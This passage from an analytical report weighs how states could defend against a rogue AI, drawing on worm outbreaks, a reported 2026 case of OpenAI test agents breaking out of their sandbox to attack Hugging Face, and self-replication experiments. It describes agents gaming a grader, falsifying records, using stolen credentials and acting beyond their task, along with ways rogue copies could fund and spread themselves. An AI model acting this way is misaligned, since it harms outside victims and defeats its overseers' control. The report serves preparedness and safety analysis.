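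There were fewer independent teams than the list of organisations suggests, however. One member estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the names on the group's list would also be on the list for any similar effort. Another blamed the growth of Zeus, a separate piece of criminal software, on everybody being busy with Conficker. This resembles the case in the first section where the pool of talent is fixed.

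### Cutting off control and removing every copy

Blocking domain names did not remove the worm from infected machines. The group pointed many of the names at its own servers, so those machines connected to them and received no reply. It could not use these connections to make the worm delete itself, because Conficker accepted only instructions that carried the author's cryptographic signature. The registries could cut off the author's control, but they had to keep blocking names for as long as infected machines remained. Removing the worm depended on the owners of millions of computers, most of whom did not know that anything was wrong.

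Members of the group told the Rendon Group that their biggest success was cutting off control and their biggest failure was removal. The first judgement deserves some caution because they were assessing their own work, and the same history says that the worm's author did not seem to have tried very hard. Infection counts support the judgement about removal. Piscitello cites an estimate of about seven million infected systems in October 2009. Asghari and colleagues still found nearly a million after six years. Nearly seven years after the worm first appeared, the internet security firm DomainTools reported that more than 700,000 infected addresses were calling in. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* gives the security firm Trend Micro's count of over 2.5 million infections in 2017, but a count of infections over a year is not comparable with a count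 of machines on one day. In *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a specialist in industrial systems describes how often old infections still turn up in the Windows machines that run critical infrastructure.

Asghari and colleagues used the records of those incoming calls to compare how fast 62 countries cleaned up. Peak infection levels ranged from 0.01 per cent to more than 1 per cent of broadband subscribers. After the peak, the number of infected machines in the median country fell by 37 per cent a year. At that rate, a country with a million infected machines would take about thirty years to get down to one.

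Several governments and industry bodies had set up national centres that passed on data about infections and helped people repair their machines. The centres had no visible effect on the growth, peak or decline of the infection. Countries with more unlicensed software and less developed computing had much higher peaks, and these two factors explained 78 per cent of the variation in peak infection per vulnerable user. Unlicensed copies matter because their users often switch off automatic updates. Finland, which has had a system for notifying owners since 2005, has kept its infection rates consistently low, so the result doesn't show that governments can do nothing.

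One explanation Asghari and colleagues consider is that internet providers saw no reason to spend money on a worm that nobody controlled any longer. If so, cutting off control of the worm weakened the incentive to remove it. The infected machines were still dangerous, though. Of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a later and more serious threat, 15 per cent also appeared in the Conficker records. That figure may be too high because machines change addresses, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6 per cent.

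Each further country that cleans up its machines proportionately reduces the damage an attacker can do, so limiting damage follows the summation rule. Eradication follows the weakest-link rule, because the worm survives as long as any country leaves it running. Leftover copies can also reinfect cleaned machines elsewhere. The Honeynet Project heard from organisations whose cleaned machines had caught the worm again after restarting, and it wrote a tool to immunise them.

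### WannaCry: one registration

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017 through another flaw in Windows, which Microsoft had issued a fix for two months earlier. It encrypted the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. Europol, the European Union's police agency, soon reported more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office later found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital trusts in England.

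Within hours Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody owned. He registered it for about ten dollars. New infections around the world dropped sharply, because each copy of the worm checked that name before doing anything else and shut down if it received an answer.

The Conficker defenders had also been registering domain names, but WannaCry's design made registration a best-shot defence. Every copy checked the same name, and the domain name system is global, so one registration worked against every copy that could reach the internet, in any country. No other registry or government had to act. An attacker that understands this will avoid leaving such a switch, so the attacker partly determines whether defence is weakest-link or best-shot.

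Hutchins stopped the worm largely by luck. He routinely registered such names to count infections, and learned only afterwards that registering this one had stopped the worm. The check was most likely there because researchers often study malicious programs in sealed environments that answer every request, so an answer from a name that should not exist would be a sign of being watched. The worm's creators had not foreseen that somebody would buy the name. If they had generated a different name for each copy, buying one would have achieved almost nothing.

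More independent defenders would mainly have sped up the discovery, since other researchers were examining the same program and one of them would probably have found the name before long. Suppose each researcher would have taken twenty hours on average, with the same chance of finding it in each hour until they succeeded. Ten of them working separately would then have produced the first answer after two hours on average. Against something that spreads by the hour, that gain could be large even when eventual success is almost certain, but the best-shot formula leaves it out because it ignores time.

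The registration also didn't decrypt any files or repair the flaw, and it did not protect machines on networks with no direct route to the internet, where the check failed and the worm carried on. The defence now depended on keeping one address online, and attackers tried to take it down with floods of traffic. Two days after the outbreak, a version appeared that checked a different name, and another researcher, Matt Suiche, registered that name. A version without any check also circulated, but its encryption component was faulty. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry halted production at factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. As with Conficker, dealing with control of the worm had been much easier than dealing with its copies and the unrepaired machines.

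### Welchia: a worm against a worm

If owners will not repair their machines, somebody else could do it for them. Members of the Conficker Working Group discussed unconventional ways of distributing the repair, but they lacked the authority and the resources. Rodney Joffe, who came to lead the group, complained in a Canadian newspaper in 2009 that a law against running programs on a computer without its owner's permission had stopped scientists and governments from releasing what he called the equivalent of vaccines.

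In August 2003, a week after a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows, an unknown programmer released another worm that used the same flaw. Antivirus firms named it Welchia or Nachi. It deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch, restarted the machine and searched for other machines to infect. It was programmed to remove itself in 2004. Welchia was designed as a countermeasure that anyone could release alone and that worked without the consent of owners or governments, as the best-shot rule requires.

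Welchia searched for new machines by sending out so many test signals that it clogged the networks it entered. It congested the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps and disrupted Air Canada's check-in. In September it forced the State Department to shut down, for several hours, the system that checks visa applicants against lists of suspects. It also infected cash machines at two financial institutions. It spread to any vulnerable computer it could reach, including those that had never had Blaster, but it had repairs only for the English, Chinese and Korean editions of Windows, so a user's computer in Brazil or Germany could be infected without being repaired. It is unclear how many machines Welchia did repair.

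The first section's formula treated every attempt as harmless, but the harm from cures like Welchia adds up, because each one brings more traffic and more mistakes. In the earlier example, states stopped after seven attempts because each bore the burden of its own. Welchia's author didn't suffer from the congestion, so had no reason to take it into account. When the harm falls on others in this way, too many attempts are more likely than too few, the reverse of the laboratory problem in which everybody waits.

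The chance that at least one defender misjudges also rises with the number who can act alone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If each of twenty capable defenders independently has a 5 per cent chance of releasing a cure that does more harm than good, the chance that at least one does so is about 64 per cent. RAND has proposed an AI that hunts other AIs, a last-resort countermeasure discussed later. Releasing one would carry the same risk with a much more capable program.

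### Where the parallel fails

Conficker's author adapted the worm to what defenders did. When researchers cut off access to a file that the first version needed, the next version carried its own copy. Four days after the Working Group announced itself, a version appeared that could be updated without the list of domain names. Copies of the worm could not make such changes themselves and had to wait for a new release. The Working Group was able to continue its work because it could take each version apart and calculate its domain names months ahead. Defenders might have no such list for a rogue AI that revised its own methods.

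A worm's copies also depend on outside control in a way that a rogue AI's might not. Conficker's machines were nearly harmless once nobody could instruct them, so the defenders could prevent most of the damage even though they failed to remove the worm. An AI that makes its own decisions could keep acting after being cut off from its other copies or its developer. Defence would then rest mainly on removal, which failed against Conficker. If the copies needed a shared resource, such as money from common accounts or a communication channel, cutting that off could still weaken them.

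A rogue AI seems easier to remove than a worm because of the hardware it would need. Conficker used so little of a machine's capacity that owners didn't notice it, and it could run on old office computers and hospital equipment. A highly capable AI would probably need powerful, expensive hardware, which leaves far fewer places to search and makes owners more likely to notice it. But unlike a worm, an AI with money could rent a data centre, and its host would then earn money from keeping it, whereas Conficker was only a nuisance to its hosts. A government might protect such a customer for its own reasons, giving the AI a haven that no worm ever had.

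The incentives would also differ with a rogue AI. Registries blocked domain names for months to contain Conficker, which had done little visible harm, partly from goodwill and partly to protect their own reputations. They might act faster against something that obviously endangered them. But the slow clean-up after Conficker suggests that many of them would stop looking if the AI went quiet and the danger seemed to have passed.

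## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps to finish a task. These agents belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Unlike the three worms, which did what they were written to do, the agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI did not intend the attack, so the agents count as a rogue AI, although they were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting to escape. The accounts of the incident don't mention weakest links or best shots, so the choice of rule is again an inference.

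OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the fullest account of the company's side. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. Fortune, in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), gives that period as 7 to 13 July. Information about who noticed what inside OpenAI before and after those days therefore comes mostly from the company itself, though it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

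### Warnings before the attack

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. No model has solved 198 of the tasks in OpenAI's trials, and some are probably impossible. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, to measure their full ability.

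Since May, agents in training had been leaving notes for each other in an internal software store that all of them could reach. By 26 May some had got onto the internet, and around then a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the notes and making connections it should not have made. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked the store offline, and the next day responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, told its maker about the flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not yet understand what the notes meant.

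Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and the company concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI had at least three warnings, and the tests stopped for about two days. If detection were simply best-shot, the first warning would have been enough.

OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI made this judgement with hindsight, and the alert of 27 June had also reached people who could have stopped the test.

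### From a message board to an attack

On 8 July agents reached the internet again, and one that could not solve its task started a new message board. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched had taken part, and they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

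According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the full investigation, the agents took four hours to find a way to produce the flag for any task. They hesitated to submit it because they had concluded, from a published paper about the test, that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had never installed such a check, so the agents spent days trying to get past something that did not exist. Most of those that turned to Hugging Face did so to learn how the scoring worked.

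On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, a Saturday, agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. About 700 joined in. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent took part. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site, gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

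The agents' own efforts followed the best-shot rule. Once one agent found the credentials, all of them could use what it had found, so each extra agent increased the chance of a discovery.

The attack was already fading when Hugging Face ended it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same moment, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. It is therefore hard to say how well Hugging Face would have done against a group that still had its coordinators.

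These details are somewhat uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI models that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that about 7 per cent of the agents' records contained falsified entries, which the agents made while practising how to fool the scoring program. The falsifications they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

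### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from beginning to end, and that the company did not know which model was behind it. A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort alerts had flagged the break-in. Hugging Face had closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. It also improved its alarms so that they reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response somewhat.

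Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender submitting attack commands for study from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The best-shot rule favoured the defenders here because they needed one capable model that would do the work, and a developer in another country had supplied it, though attackers can download the same model.

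OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised another alert. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of more of OpenAI's research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different model from the main attackers and had picked up keys that earlier agents had left behind.

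At first OpenAI saw no link with Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside website, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials on OpenAI's list, because its own investigators had found that an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's evidence also included the address of an OpenAI server and the account the agents had used on the outside website. On 21 July, ten days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

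SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's disclosure as the victim's view, to which OpenAI then added what the victim could not see. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, and OpenAI did not know that its misbehaving agents had a victim outside the company. Identifying the source therefore required both of them, as under the weakest-link rule. A RAND exercise described later centers on the same difficulty of attribution.

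### Which rule held for each step

| Defensive step | Who could take it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agents off the internet | OpenAI | Weakest-link across the possible routes |
| Notice the attack | Any victim, or OpenAI | Best-shot |
| Shut the agents out of a victim's systems | That victim | Each protects itself |
| Find out whose agents they were | Hugging Face and OpenAI together | Weakest-link between the two |
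| Deny the agents outside websites | Every website and its users | Weakest-link |
| Stop the agents | OpenAI | One actor, so the rules coincide |

OpenAI closed the routes it knew of when it rebuilt its software store on 6 July, but the agents found another within two days. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls on each route. This makes each route a best-shot defence, because one working control is enough to stop an agent. Three independent controls that each stop an attempt with probability 0.8 would together stop it with probability 0.992. But the chance that they would stop all of 1,200 independent attempts is less than one in ten thousand. Real attempts are not independent, and the agents mostly tried variations on the same ideas, but they also shared whatever worked, so one success could do as much harm as 1,200.

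Hugging Face, by contrast, resembled the islander in the first section who builds a dyke around his whole plot. It made itself safe, and could do so regardless of what OpenAI did. This protected nobody else, and the agents were still active inside OpenAI's systems six days later.

Stopping the agents depended on OpenAI alone. With a single actor, the smallest contribution is also the largest, so the weakest-link and best-shot rules give the same result. Another state could have helped only by putting pressure on OpenAI or cutting off its computers, and neither was necessary because the company wanted the agents stopped as soon as it understood what they were doing. This could be different if the operator were in a rival country. Each additional state with its own advanced developers is another place such agents could come from, and a victim abroad may find the operator harder to reach or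 believe.

### The outside websites

The agents stored files and passed on data through websites unrelated to the test. Between 9 and 13 July they used an account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", after finding a password that the account's owner had exposed. They made a base for the attack out of an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to anyone. They also sent requests through a public testing service and a website that takes screenshots, returned results through text-sharing sites, and left instructions and stolen data in public datasets on Hugging Face itself. In September, Modern Diplomacy reported OpenAI's statement that agents had used at least ten additional websites (*OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Used 10+ Sites for Unauthorized Communications*, 2026).

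Denying agents such places is a weakest-link task, like blocking Conficker's domain names. The weak points were mostly careless users. Modal says nobody breached its platform, and OpenAI found no harm to Organization 1 beyond the misuse of one account. Many of the services were open to the public and worked as designed.

Nobody needed to close all of these sites, because OpenAI could stop the agents at the source. Its staff disabled 311 internal message stores within the first hours of 20 July. If the agents had been running beyond OpenAI's reach, defenders would have faced a problem much more like Conficker, with websites in every country in place of domain names. An additional state would then have mattered if it had contained websites whose operators no other government could ask to cooperate.

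*Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack* (Euronews, 1 October 2026) reports that agents unsuccessfully tried to hack US and Canadian government websites. The evidence suggests that the agents belonged to Google and OpenAI, but the researchers could not say with confidence who was responsible.

### Why this did not test survival in a haven

A haven matters only if an AI can keep running there after its developer has tried to stop it. None of the accounts reports that any copy of the models left OpenAI. The agents ran in OpenAI's research environment and reached Hugging Face from there. The programs they left on Hugging Face's servers fetched and ran commands, so they could do little without agents to send new ones. Stopping the agents at OpenAI therefore stopped them everywhere, whereas a worm's author can't stop it once it has been released.

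A cloud provider probably owned some of the hardware the agents ran on, since OpenAI mentions a public cloud and a managed cloud service among the systems involved. But OpenAI controlled the hardware, which is what matters for the haven question. The provider may also have been able to cut the agents off, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

OpenAI was willing to shut down the models responsible, but it took ten days to be sure that it had shut everything down. It began stopping runs on 19 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work on that family of models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more little-used version from the same family. Nothing suggests that this version took part in the attack, but earlier searches had missed it even though the searchers had access to the company's own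 records. A government searching data centres that it doesn't run could expect to miss more, which is a reason for caution about high values of p, the chance that a state keeps a rogue AI off its territory.

We can also learn little from the agents' aims about a system that wanted to survive. The agents reasoned about the score. Those with little time left would wreck their own runs to find out something useful to the others, which is close to the opposite of self-preservation. An AI trying to survive would probably have copied itself elsewhere before doing anything as conspicuous as attacking a well-known company.

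### When detection is best-shot

Noticing looks like the clearest best-shot task in the whole case, since one good pair of eyes is enough to discover an attack. But noticing stops nothing unless the warning reaches somebody who can act, and unless that person then acts. Suppose that each of n watchers independently notices an attack with chance d, that each notice reaches the operator of the AI with chance r, and that an operator who has received at least one warning acts on it with chance a. The chance that somebody stops the AI is then

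a × (1 − (1 − dr)^n)

With ten watchers and d = 0.3, at least one notices with chance 0.97. If only half of their warnings get through, the chance that the operator hears of the attack is 0.80. If the operator acts on a warning half the time, the chance of stopping the AI is 0.40. Doubling the number of watchers raises that only to 0.48, while raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts it to 0.72. The chance can never exceed a, however many states are watching. (The figures are illustrative, as before.)

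Before the attack, the weak term at OpenAI was a. Warnings had reached the company, but the people who received them let the test continue or restarted it after repairs. After the attack, the weak term was r, because Hugging Face knew what had happened but did not know whom to tell.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. This was a good response up to a point, because a public announcement can reach an operator whose identity is unknown. OpenAI saw the announcement within a day, but it recognised its own agents only after an unrelated alert and a chance comparison of credentials. The announcement listed no server addresses or account names that other companies could have looked for in their own records. Including the address of OpenAI's server might have saved three days. However, publishing such details shows an attacker what the defenders know and can expose bystanders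 whose accounts the attacker has used.

Two other cases from 2026 show how much depends on whether a warning reaches someone who can act on it. In July, during runs carried out by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, one software maintainer refused malicious code. A maintainer decides which changes go into a shared program, so the person who noticed could also act, and r and a were both close to 1. That refusal was enough to protect that program, but it would not protect another program with a less careful maintainer. In Australia, a report of access in June to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, reached the government only in September. However good the detection was, the warning arrived about three months after the access. By contrast, the agents at Hugging Face had needed less than 13 hours to get from one worker to administrative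 control of several groups of servers.

### What has changed since

OpenAI has concentrated on its own response, the a of the formula. Its monitors are to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If the staff they alert cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also writing rules on who may stop a run and who must tell outside parties. These would be large improvements on July, provided that people follow them when a pause is expensive. (The broader pauses in training that followed belong to the later discussion of agreements.)

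METR has argued for outside investigators after every serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR estimates a full inquiry might take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could first give the public and other parties the basic facts. The narrower inquiry is more useful for warning other developers, because they would learn sooner what to look for in their own systems. The investigation at OpenAI began on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, and its results appeared four weeks later.

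On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued guidance on "control incidents". RAND has also worked on preparedness for a loss of control. Government guidance can help with r if it gives a victim somewhere to send a warning when the operator is unknown, and with a if it settles beforehand who has to respond. It does not by itself compel a company to send a warning or to respond.

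An American contact point is also of limited use to a victim whose attacker is running in another country, unless that country has a contact point that responds. For a single incident, only the operator's country matters, but over a series of incidents in different countries, all of those governments have to pass warnings on. If five countries host advanced developers and each has an independent 0.9 chance of doing so, the chance that all five would is 0.59. So although having more states watching makes it more likely that somebody notices an attack, having developers in more states makes it more likely that a warning isn't passed on.

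## A rogue AI that copies itself into a country that will not act

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because all of them ran on computers it controlled. The weakest-link claim is about an AI that has escaped its developer's control and found a haven. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, whose staff later investigated the Hugging Face attack, described how this might happen. In that account, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone who has them can run) escape through theft, a leak or the model's own actions. Copies of the model then earn money, use it to obtain computers, start more copies and hide in many places to avoid shutdown.

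METR's researchers found no decisive barrier to such a population growing very large. For example, they estimated that the copies would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the trade in email scams that trick businesses into paying the wrong account. No model at the time could carry out every step, so this was an argument about what might become possible.

### Earning money and multiplying

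Later work has suggested other sources of income. In a hypothetical scenario in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI inside a laboratory makes plausible requests for more computing power and copies its weights to outside cloud servers with stolen credentials. It then pays for more servers with rewards that companies offer for reporting software flaws, which it collects in cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) treats access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, an AI might also sell its services on a freelancing site, or steal people's accounts with commercial AI providers so that somebody else pays.

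Nobody has reported an AI operating this way. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper about AI systems that would pay their own running costs and copy themselves across cloud platforms, acknowledges that today's agents typically depend on a human operator for computing power and tools.

Small models are cheap to run. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the rent for a single chip that can run a model with 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) at one to two dollars an hour. At that price, $100 million a year would keep roughly 6,000 to 11,000 copies running continuously.

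Whether the population grows depends on what each copy earns compared with its rent. Suppose a copy earns m times its rent each month and spends everything on the next month's rent, for itself and for new copies. Suppose also that the authorities shut down a share d of the copies each month. The population is then multiplied every month by

R = m(1 − d)

Like an infectious disease, the AI spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If m = 1.2 and nobody shuts any copies down, the number of copies grows by 20% a month and doubles in about four months. To stop the growth, the authorities would have to shut down one copy in six each month, or two in three if m = 3. m would probably fall as more copies competed for the same victims or customers. METR's estimate is for a fixed share of the market, so it does not settle whether this would happen.

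### What the experiments have found

The evidence that models can copy themselves has become much stronger since 2024. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of tests of the separate skills an AI would need to replicate itself. They tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models were improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which published the work, reported that the models did well at obtaining computing power but badly at setting up copies on it and keeping them there. An AI that lacked one of these skills probably could not replicate, but having each skill separately would not prove that it could.

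In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by telling AI agents to break into a second machine on a test network and set up a working copy of a model there. The table shows how often the agents succeeded, excluding runs in which they refused.

| Model | Released | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
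| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because their own weights stay with their developers. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen models. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself, and in one run it went from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

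The test machines were easy targets because each had a flaw that the researchers had planted and none of the protection that a company would normally add. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips. But a low success rate gives little protection if failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion.

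In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters on fifteen Android television boxes (Zhou and Freeman, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). The boxes cost about $55 each, and the model produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules*, 2026). At that speed, a 300-word answer would take about a quarter of an hour. In a separate test on eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face had used to analyse the July attack, reached all eight in four trials out of five. The researchers regard this as an upper bound on real-world success because the devices required no password. GLM-5.2 was also installing a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*.

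Zhou and Freeman expect models small enough for such devices to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. That forecast needs independent checking, partly because Anthropic competes with the developers of freely downloadable models. The experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres (*AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, The Korea Times, 2026).

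These experiments measure ability and are weak evidence of whether an AI would try. Air and colleagues cite UK AISI, which found that success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts. They also record that Anthropic and OpenAI have both stopped treating replication as a capability that triggers stronger safeguards or holds back a release. The companies have given this ability less weight while it was growing, perhaps because they consider other dangers more urgent.

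### One haven is enough, if three things hold

METR's account does not mention weakest links, so applying the weakest-link rule to it is an inference. Strictly applied, the rule implies that a single haven makes every other country's efforts useless. This is true only if the AI can survive and grow in the haven and reach the rest of the world from there.

To survive, a rogue AI needs only one copy on a suitable computer, with electricity and a government that does not interfere. A government might leave it alone because it hasn't noticed the AI, lacks the skill to remove it, earns money from it, or sees it as a useful weapon against a rival. Almost any country could meet this condition, including those with no AI industry, so the strict weakest-link rule looks right for survival. An AI that could run on cheap household devices might not need such a country, since it could survive wherever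 owners failed to remove it, as the Conficker worm did.

A rogue AI needs chips to grow, and few countries have many of them. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. In a dataset of large computing clusters that the research group Epoch AI published the same year, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power and China about 15 per cent. Both findings are rough, because Epoch's dataset covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total and several Gulf states have since been building large data centres. Still, a rogue AI would soon run out of good hardware in most countries.

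This makes a large difference to the arithmetic. In the first section, twenty states that each held with chance 0.95 all held with chance 0.36. Now suppose that five of the twenty have many chips and fifteen have few. Each still has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a haven, but a haven turns into a danger to other countries with chance 0.8 if it has many chips and 0.02 if it has few. The chance that no dangerous haven appears is

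(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁵ × (1 − 0.05 × 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 0.80

Adding another state with many chips lowers this by about 0.03, and adding another with few chips lowers it by less than 0.001. A state with few chips is a weak link that matters little on its own, though a great many of them add up. With 185 such states instead of fifteen, the chance falls to 0.68. (The inputs are illustrative.)

An AI could try to get round the chip shortage by keeping one copy in the haven and running others on rented chips abroad, but other governments and the companies that own the data centres can shut those copies down. The Oxford researchers found that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. In many countries, therefore, Washington or Beijing could stop a rogue AI, as the local government could, by putting pressure on the company that runs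 the machines. That pressure might not work if the host government seized the data centre.

The third condition, reach, seems easy to meet, since Qwen3.6-27B crossed three continents in an afternoon. But arriving in a country is different from lasting there. Suppose a haven has room for 100 copies, which together start 100 new ones abroad every month, and that defenders abroad keep R at 0.6. The number of copies abroad then settles at

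100 / (1 − 0.6) = 250

If the haven disappeared, the copies abroad would die out within about a year. If R abroad were above 1, the AI would spread with or without the haven. So the haven decides whether the AI survives only when defence elsewhere is good enough to make it die out there. How large the AI becomes depends mostly on the haven's own hardware and on R in the rest of the world. The strict weakest-link rule describes eradication well, as it did with Conficker, but it exaggerates how much protection other countries lose.

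The exception is a haven with a great many chips, such as the United States or China. Each could host a very large number of copies, and other countries would find these two the hardest to aid, pressure, cut off or attack. Their governments would probably have strong reasons to act, because the AI would threaten them first. But if one of them believed that it controlled the AI, or that the AI was hurting only its rival, the weakest-link problem would be at its worst.

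### Aid to a government that cannot act

If the haven's authorities are willing to act but unable to, the cheapest response is to help them. One rich state could send investigators and equipment, or pay internet providers to clean up their customers' devices. This turns a weakest-link problem into one that a single strong state can solve, provided that the potential donors do not all wait for one another, as happened in the laboratory games.

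There is some evidence that such work succeeds. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when an internet provider quarantined customers infected with Mirai, a worm that hijacked cameras and other household devices, 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent among customers who got no notification. But Mirai was an easy case because restarting a device removes it, whereas an AI stored on the device might well survive.

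The remaining 8 per cent would still count as a failure under the strict rule. In a network of two million devices, that would be 160,000, enough to run more than 10,000 slow copies of the AI, each on a group of fifteen television boxes.

### Pressure, and the case of REvil

Aid does little good if the government does not want it, but other states can threaten sanctions, prosecute officials, withhold trade or offer something in return. Russia's treatment of the ransomware group REvil shows what such measures can achieve. The group encrypted organisations' files and demanded payment to unlock them. In mid-2021 it extorted $11 million from the meat processor JBS and hit up to 1,500 businesses through the software company Kaseya. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and the authorities had mostly tolerated such groups as long as their victims were abroad.

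On 9 July 2021 President Biden told President Putin by phone that he expected Russia to act, and afterwards indicated that the United States might attack the servers itself. Four days later REvil's websites went offline, and nobody has publicly established why. They returned in September. In October, Reuters reported that the United States and partner countries had hacked the group and forced it offline again. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation ended. Russian courts eventually convicted eight of the men but released four of them in 2025 for time already served.

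Pressure worked to some extent, but it took six months, depended on relations that soon collapsed, and dealt with one group among many. The analysis company Chainalysis counted more than a billion dollars in ransomware payments worldwide in 2023. The October operation came closest to the best-shot rule, since a few capable states disrupted the group from outside without needing Moscow's help.

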